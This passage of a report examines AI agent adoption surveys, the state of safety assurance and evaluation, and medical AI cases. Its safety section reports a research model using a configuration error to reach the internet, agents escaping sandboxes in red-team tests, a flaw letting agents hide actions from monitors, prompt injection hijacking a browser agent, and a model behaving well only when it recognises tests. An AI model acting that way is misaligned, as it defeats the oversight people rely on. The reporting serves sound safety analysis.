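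Reported financial gains have not become more common as adoption has grown. In both years, about 37% of respondents said AI had contributed at all to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. The question covered all AI, so the answers don't show whether agents in particular raise earnings, and firms that began scaling this year may see gains later.

The US Census Bureau has a much better sample, but it asks about AI in general, not agents specifically. Every two weeks it asks a panel of about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the results, shows the share rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Large firms use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculates that the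 six-survey average for firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

In late October the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence", to comply with an executive order. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new wording has made no obvious difference so far.

The Census figure also sets a rough upper limit on agent adoption. Every agent is a kind of AI, so if 25% of US firms use any AI, at most 25% can be using agents, unless managers fail to recognise the AI in their software.

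### Software as the leading case

Programmers have adopted agents earlier and more heavily than most other workers. Researchers can estimate this use without surveys because agents often leave traces on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. One such trace is a note naming the agent as co-author of a change. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same researchers as *Agentic Much?*, estimated that 15–19% of GitHub projects showed such traces in mid-October 2025. Robbes and colleagues later put the share at 22–29% in a sample of 128,018 projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) calls agents "already ubiquitous" in its sample of newly created projects and finds that agents built a large proportion of them almost entirely.

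A trace of agent use may come from one small change or from most of the project, so the share of projects with traces does not measure how much of the programming agents do. It can also understate the share of projects that use agents, because some agents leave no trace that researchers can detect.

AI companies report that AI writes much of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed it. Both figures are self-reported, and both companies sell coding tools. Neither figure measures the human work of deciding what to build, checking the code and fixing it.

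In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of which AI tools they used, and compared adopters with similar developers who had not adopted the tools. They measured coding activity by commits, which are saved changes to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work more autonomously. The step to more autonomous agents therefore raised commits by about 17% (2.8 / 2.4), much less than the previous step.

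Those extra commits led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no rise in total usage. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. People still have to decide whether a program is worth releasing, test it and persuade others to use it.

They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At that value, more of one is worth little without more of the other. A standard formula shows how strong the effect can be. If coding and the remaining human work matter equally, and both start at 1, then:

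output = (½ × coding^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

Raising coding to 2.8 while human work stays at 1 increases output by about 24%, and even unlimited coding would increase it by only 26%. The equal weights are this report's illustrative assumption, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases. Developers may also have been more likely to adopt an agent when starting a busy project, so the tools may not have caused the whole increase in commits.

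### Work handed over outside software

Evidence on other kinds of work is thinner and mostly covers AI in general rather than agents. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI was changing workers' tasks. About 117,000 responded, roughly 10% of those asked. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

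In the clinic, a chatbot that answers questions about the stock would count as helping with a task, while an agent that does all the ordering would count as replacing one. By early 2026, most firms that used AI had not handed any tasks over to it completely. The survey ended before much of that year's growth, so a larger share may have done so by now.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, or single requests to act, that customers' agents made through the company's public service. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Counting calls somewhat overstates software's lead, because coding takes many small steps. If a coding agent makes 200 calls to fix a bug and a clinic's agent makes five to order antibiotics, software accounts for 98% of the calls but half of the jobs.

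### How much autonomy people allow

Anthropic also measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds and barely changed. But the longest one in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling slightly. A few users were giving the agent much more freedom.

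Users also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users switched off these requests in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its working stretches compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't include problems that users failed to notice.

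Across the customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These figures come from one company, which used Claude to classify the calls and could not see what happened in its customers' wider systems, so a person might have reviewed an action later, and some of the riskiest calls may have been tests.

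Surveys of managers contradict each other about AI agents' autonomy. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, linked to the consultancy Avanade. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports one by the technology site VentureBeat. Another comes from the payments and business technology publisher PYMNTS. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* ("Only 10% of companies allow AI agents to make decisions without human involvement") reports a survey by the IT company Tata Consultancy Services.

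| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million | AI that can act within set rules without routine review, or finish a process without approval | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI |
| Plumb | Organisations that deploy autonomous agents | Allowing some changes to live software without human review, or preparing to within a year | 56% |
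| PYMNTS | Large US companies | Willing to let agents complete tasks, either with approval or independently | 20% |
| Sostav | More than 1,300 leaders in 25 countries | Letting agents make decisions across several functions without approval | 10% |

The figures differ mostly because the survey questions differ. The Vanson Bourne survey includes predictive analytics and older kinds of process automation, which companies have run unattended for years. Tata asks about decisions that cut across departments, which is a much stricter test. The VentureBeat figure combines what organisations do with what they plan to do. It fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, but one month's change is not enough to show a trend. The drop could reflect growing caution after that summer's incidents or simply a different group of respondents.

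### Cancelled projects and second thoughts

Several early adopters have become more selective about using agents. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reports that Adobe, Salesforce, Kyndryl and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan found agents worthwhile when they deployed fewer of them for narrower purposes and redesigned the work around them. In McKinsey's survey, one respondent in five said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

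The research firm Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, according to *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026). Adoption could grow even if this forecast is right, since a company that starts ten projects and cancels four still has six more than before.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. He was talking about the technology rather than customers' use of it, but his remark has some credibility because Meta has invested heavily in AI and has good reason to sound optimistic.

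### Why the surveys disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three good surveys of AI use in late 2025 that had very different results. About 18% of US firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

All three can be right. Suppose a town has nine clinics with ten employees each and a hospital with 910, and only the hospital uses AI. Then 10% of employers use AI, but 91% of employees work for one that does. Allen thinks such differences in sampling and in what each survey counts are probably the main reason for the gap, but they do not explain all of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that when the Census researchers weighted their results by employment, the share rose from 18% to 32%, which is still far below 78%. The 78% figure comes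 from a survey of senior executives, who may know more about their firm's AI or may feel pressure to report some.

Estimates of AI use among small businesses depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. In the Census data for October 2026, between 21% and 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees used AI. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure of 66%. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) cites a figure of 86% from Goldman Sachs, which surveyed 2,473 graduates of its own business training programme. People who sign up for business training are probably keener than most owners to try new tools.

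Differing definitions of an agent also make adoption harder to measure. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports that 18% of AI-using owners in the Goldman Sachs survey used agentic AI. The survey counted QuickBooks AI Agents separately, as AI built into existing software. An owner who relies on that product might reasonably tell another survey that they use agents.

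Counting trials can also inflate adoption totals. McKinsey's 2025 survey found that 23% of organisations were scaling agents and 39% were experimenting with them, which the Montana Standard combined into 62% at least testing them. The share is much lower under a stricter definition. According to Inc. Russia, only about 15% of 501 leaders told Deloitte that their companies used several agents in a coordinated way at scale.

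Many sponsors also have something to sell. Consultancies benefit when executives fear falling behind, and security companies benefit when agents seem widespread and badly controlled. These interests can affect which questions they ask and which answers they publicise, even if the figures are accurate. The Census Bureau has no such interest, which is a good reason to give its slower series more weight despite the low response rate.

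### Which kinds of adoption are fast

Adoption is clearly fast in software, where records of actual use support companies' claims. It also looks fast among large organisations moving from trials to regular use, but the evidence for this is mostly staff surveys. Adoption has barely increased among small organisations on McKinsey's measure, and there is little evidence that firms outside software have handed much work over to agents completely.

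Overall AI use is growing steadily. In Census data, the share of US firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in about 46 weeks. If it kept rising at that rate, half of US firms would be using some form of AI by late 2029, and fewer would be using agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will spread slowly therefore fits the economy as a whole better than it fits programming.

Autonomy is growing mainly among experienced users and in a small number of very long runs, and neither change is visible in averages. Knowing that an agent typically works alone for 45 seconds is little help in judging the risk from one that works alone for 45 minutes, particularly if it can change software that thousands of other firms depend on.

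## Whether safety assurance is keeping pace

An organisation that lets an agent run alone for 45 minutes needs stronger evidence of the agent's safety than one that checks on it every minute. A developer or customer can set out that evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe for a stated use. For example, a clinic's safety case for a purchasing agent might claim that, while ordering from five approved suppliers, the agent will never waste more than £2,000 a month or leave an essential medicine out of stock for more than a day.

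Each half of that claim needs its own support. The clinic's bank can enforce a monthly limit of £2,000, and the clinic can test the limit by attempting a payment that exceeds it. The bank can't ensure that the shelves stay full, so the clinic also needs either a nurse who checks the stock every day or good evidence of how the agent behaves. This evidence is hard to get because agents do long tasks in unpredictable surroundings, run as many copies at once, and can sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

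### The arithmetic of testing

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and its errors are independent, it finishes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To do so 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

Testers also need many runs to rule out rare failures. If an agent passes 300 out of 300 tests, they can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300). At a 1% failure rate, a million runs by customers would produce about 10,000 failures. The number of tests without a failure needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million tests.

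Other industries also have safety targets that are impractical to verify by testing alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take about three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Aviation therefore relies on design as well. Regulators require flight-critical software to be deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same circumstances. Agents built on language models do not meet that standard. When Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, results still varied from run to run.

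The statistics also depend on the tests resembling real use. The clinic's agent might pass 300 tests on last year's supplier websites and then encounter a redesigned order form or a fraudulent invoice.

Copies of the same agent can also fail at the same time. Suppose 10,000 clinics use the same purchasing agent. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of placing a bad order on any day, about 100 clinics will be affected each day, and suppliers can probably cope. If the copies instead share a flaw that appears on 1% of days, perhaps when a large supplier changes its price list, all 10,000 will place bad orders on the same day, three or four times a year. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, and testing a single copy would not show which one applies.

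A model that recognises tests is harder still to assess, as AISI acknowledged when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of their runs (0.2 × 5%). Running more of the same tests would make that 1% estimate more precise, but no closer to 5%.

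### More accurate but not much more reliable

Developers usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of what an operator needs to know. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they also measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and does little harm when it fails.

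To measure the consistency of results, they ran each task five times and calculated:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)^2

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. Suppose two purchasing agents each complete 80% of orders. The first always succeeds with four suppliers and always fails with the fifth, so it scores 1, and the nurse can handle the fifth supplier herself. The second succeeds 80% of the time with every supplier, so it scores 0.36, and the nurse has to check every order.

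Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains in customer service and barely any on the general tasks. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when requests were reworded.

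More encouragingly, the newest models broke the airline's rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would worry a clinic that gives an agent its bank details. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well on average.

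The evidence from Rabanser and colleagues is too narrow to show how reliable agents are in general. They used two sets of tasks with one scaffold for each, left out deliberate attacks, and had a language model judge the violations. They ran 26 airline tasks five times each, which gives only 130 runs per model, too few to reveal rare disasters. Faulty tasks can also make agents look worse than they are. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, and when Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, predictability and safety scores rose for almost every agent.

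### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert needs, then fits a curve relating length to the agent's chance of success. In January 2026 METR (2026) had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. In March METR (2026) explained that none took more than 30 hours and that the choice of tasks often made estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. With that uncertainty, an estimate of 12 hours could mean anything from six to 24. METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

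METR published new results in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

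Evaluators may not be able to develop longer tests quickly enough. METR's original 2025 study found that the time horizon, the length of tasks agents can complete as measured by how long they take human experts, was doubling about every seven months. Among recent models, it has doubled about every four months. At the faster rate, agents would be able to complete tasks four times as long as they can handle today in eight months. Timing three experts on each of 100 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years for one person working full time.

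Critics think the time horizon exaggerates what agents can do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work. If these critics are right, safety assurance has less capability to catch up with. But a time horizon measures what an agent can finish without counting any damage it does along the way, so a lower figure would not make any particular agent safe.

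### What developers disclose

A clinic choosing an agent can use only the evidence it can see. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. It follows the index by Casper and colleagues but covers fewer agents in more depth.

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates, which they found mostly with the help of language models. To qualify, an agent had to work with limited supervision, pursue complex goals, change things outside itself and handle a variety of tasks. It also needed wide public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in AI safety or transparency initiatives. The product had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. The 30 that qualified were 12 chat products, five agents that operate a browser or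 computer, and 13 platforms for business workflows.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. Each person filled in the same fields for every agent, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers used only public information and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

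Eight of the index's 45 fields cover safety, evaluation and social impact, with 240 entries in total. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56%. The eight fields make up 18% of the index but contain 59% of its 227 blank entries.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chat products | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| Browser and computer agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
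| Business platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |

Of the 30 agents, only Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gives users little chance to step in while it carries out a request. Staufer and colleagues found no agent-specific safety evaluation or outside testing for it, although security researchers had shown that instructions hidden in web pages could hijack it.

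A company may test an agent thoroughly and keep the results private, so missing disclosure does not prove that no safety work was done. Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" separately from confirmed absence. They also left out features of the underlying models, so an agent built on a well-tested model could still have blank entries. The index is a snapshot, and companies may have published more during 2026. But the clinic cannot use private test results as evidence in its own safety case.

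It is often unclear who is responsible for producing that evidence. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents on OpenAI's models, but HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the models. An outside firm has tried to break into Breeze's systems, but HubSpot has not published the method or the results. A clinic that built its purchasing agent this way would have to combine evidence from three organisations, none of which had tested the finished agent.

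### What organisations that use agents report

Deloitte, which sells advice on governing AI, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for a report published in January 2026. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. The gap is less alarming than it looks because it compares current governance with expected use, and a company that plans to start using agents in 2027 doesn't need a mature governance model yet.

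Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security managers, 62% of whom agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The question covered AI tools in general, so some respondents may have had chatbots in mind. The answers about agents are more useful. While 84% said they knew how AI was reaching their data and systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. When asked for their two main controls, respondents chose a written definition of what an agent may do least often.

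The survey is linked to Illumio, which sells software for restricting which computers can communicate, and an Illumio executive comments on the results in the article. Cisco's Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% of them said nobody at their organisation had clear responsibility for monitoring AI.

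All three companies make money by fixing the problem they found, but managers have little reason to understate their own controls, so the 49% figure for those who said they could audit every action is more likely to be too high than too low.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law rarely requires anyone to show that a particular agent is safe. METR's reference for laboratory staff covers four sets of rules for developers of the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, well over a year after agents broke into Hugging Face.

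The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. The Act also sets stricter duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties come close to making assurance compulsory, but the EU has delayed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in July 2026.

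Even then, the high-risk duties would probably not apply to the clinic's purchasing agent. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, and ordering stock is not on its list of high-risk uses, however autonomous the agent is.

US federal policy relies mostly on voluntary commitments. Six large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have promised the White House independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Such promises can lead to real inspections, but a company can withdraw its promise if keeping it becomes expensive.

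### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI set itself a stricter rule than the law did. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well if the capability is "Critical".

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

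The company used the time to isolate untrusted code, restrict network access and extend its monitoring. Automated classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the agent's actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In serious cases, staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A response within an hour can interrupt an attack that lasts for days, but it is too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take seconds.

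A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and that agents taking any easy route to the internet would still have been visible to its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October.

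The pauses are strong evidence that assurance had fallen behind. OpenAI had already been running its most capable models in systems that agents could escape, and it learned this by looking for weaknesses after an incident. A sound safety case would have required looking for them before running the models there.

The pauses are also evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. OpenAI held back even internal use of its best models and accepted significant costs and delays. But both pauses were short, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have waited a year for repairs. Both also came after something had gone wrong, and they applied to the company's research systems, not to agents that customers were already using.

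### Outside checks since October

Outsiders have since been able to see more of developers' work, but they cannot always confirm what developers tell them. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

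Anthropic went further in October and gave six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. UA.News reports that the researchers can publish their findings without the company's approval, although it can ask them to remove information such as customer data and details of model design. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that six people could audit a leading AI company, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

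Outside assessors may be unable to publish much of what they learn about a developer. In a separate study, METR spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but argued that the details would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

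METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The data included three models that Anthropic had not released but that its staff could use. Models therefore need safety assurance for use inside the company even when they are not released to the public.

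Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that faster progress also shortens the time available for testing. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes three months. If a new model arrives every six months, testers finish three months before the next one. If a new model arrives every three months, they finish just as the model they tested is superseded.

Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said that it had not reached that point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote after METR's study that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". If she is right, those safeguards are already due. The disagreement also shows a weakness in such promises, which is that the company making them decides when they take effect.

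### Signs that the gap is closing or widening

The next AI Agent Index could help show whether the gap is closing. It probably is if developers have published safety evaluations for most of the highly autonomous agents, up from four of 13, especially if outsiders have repeated the tests. Independent confirmation of OpenAI's repairs would also be evidence of progress. A pause that began because a safety case was incomplete, before any agent had escaped, would be stronger evidence than either.

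The gap between adoption and safety assurance would be widening if developers regularly replaced models before testers had finished evaluating them, or if the EU again postponed its obligations for high-risk AI systems. It would also be a bad sign if agents whose actions nobody can audit did more work unattended, even if fewer incidents were reported.

The clinic could justify using a purchasing agent now, without waiting for all of this, if it set a hard spending limit and checked its shelves every day. Before removing either safeguard, it should ask the seller how many orders the agent has placed for similar clinics, how many went wrong and who compiled those figures.

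## Whether advances in medicine needed agents

Bengio's claim at Davos that AI for medicine is not agentic is hard to test by listing famous systems, because an agent can make a discovery that a predictor would also have made. It is more useful to ask three questions about each advance:

1. Was the system an agent?
2. Did its choice of actions contribute something that a predictor and a research team would not have supplied?
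3. Was the result a proven benefit to patients, or only a candidate for one?

Nobody can rerun history with a different system, so any answer about what an agent contributed is partly a guess. Proof matters because claims in this field are often vague. For example, Bengio (2025), in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, counts help with developing new drugs among the benefits AI is already bringing, but "help" could mean a promising laboratory result or a medicine already on the market.

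### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

The program first looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they are probably close together in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network combines these clues with estimates of the distances between positions, then gives coordinates for the atoms and a confidence score for each part of the chain. In a blind contest in 2020, its median error for the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next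 best method's was nearly three. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs.

Neither version of AlphaFold is an agent in any useful sense, because each returns a structure and then stops. AlphaFold has clearly benefited science, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But patients benefit only indirectly, since a drug designer who knows a protein's shape must still find a molecule that binds to it, reaches the right tissue and does no serious harm.

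### Screening molecules for antibiotics

In 2020 James Collins, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a predictor to search for antibiotics. They tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli* and found that 120 of them, about 5%, stopped it growing. They then trained a neural network to predict this effect from a molecule's atoms and bonds, and used it to score about 6,000 compounds that companies had developed for other purposes. They tested 99 of the highest-scoring compounds, and 51 stopped *E. coli* growing.

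At the original rate of 5%, finding 51 active compounds would have taken about 1,000 tests. The network reduced testing by less than this suggests, because producing its training data had already taken 2,335 tests. But a trained network can also score libraries far too big for any laboratory to test, and the same team used theirs on more than 100 million molecules.

The researchers picked one compound that looked unlike existing antibiotics and named it halicin. It cleared infections in mice, including one with a bacterium that resists most drugs. Later projects found abaucin, which targets that same species, and used generative models to design new compounds against gonorrhoea and the resistant bacterium MRSA. People chose the tests used for training, the compounds to pursue and the animal experiments. The papers announcing these compounds report results in cells and mice, so the compounds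 are candidate drugs.

### Reading mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång at Lund University, offers much better evidence of benefit to patients. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard screening or to AI-supported screening, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

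Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings with it. False alarms were about equally common. The extra detections might have included slow cancers that would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with the software and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18), but the result showed that screening with the software was not meaningfully worse. The trial did not show that the software reduces deaths from breast cancer.

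The software only produced scores. A fixed rule assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two, and doctors decided whom to call back.

### A drug designed with generative models

Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One program used biological data and published research to rank proteins that might drive the disease, and identified one called TNIK. Generative models then proposed molecules to block it. Other programs scored each proposal on properties such as its predicted binding to TNIK, and the models adjusted their proposals to score higher. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 molecules. The company says it had a candidate ready for safety studies 18 months after choosing the target.

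Searching for high scores is goal-directed in a weak sense, but these models could only propose molecules and could not act outside the computer. Rentosertib therefore counts as a non-agentic case, though a less clear one than AlphaFold.

A trial in China gave rentosertib or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks, mainly to check the drug's safety. On average, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than before, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 less. These averages are uncertain because the groups were small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 11 to 186 millilitres for the high dose and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. Rentosertib is promising, but only a larger, longer trial can show whether it works.

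### Agents that propose and interpret experiments

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Agents built on the Gemini model then draft hypotheses from the literature, and other agents criticise them. The system compares the hypotheses in pairs and rewrites the best ones for further rounds. It allocates its own computing time, but people carry out the experiments.

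In one test, the system suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In another, the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found the answer but not yet published it. After two days, the system's top hypothesis matched their answer.

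Penadés's group had taken about ten years, but the comparison overstates what the system did. The group spent much of that time finding the right question and doing experiments, and it had already published an important part of the answer in a 2023 paper. The agents combined published clues well, which is useful to a busy laboratory, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from the agents' choices and how much from the underlying model.

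Robin, which the nonprofit FutureHouse presented in May 2025, went further because it used new results to decide what to do next. FutureHouse used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's agents read the literature and suggested helping cells in the retina clear away debris. They proposed drugs, which people tested on cells. Another agent analysed the data, and Robin suggested measuring gene activity and testing a second round of drugs. The best drug was ripasudil, which Japan had already approved for glaucoma.

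The agents chose the hypothesis and the experiments and interpreted the results, while people did the lab work. Researchers were already studying drugs of the same type as ripasudil for other eye diseases, so a specialist could plausibly have had the same idea. The evidence comes from cells in a dish, and no trial has shown that ripasudil saves the sight of people with the disease.

### The enzyme system of September 2026

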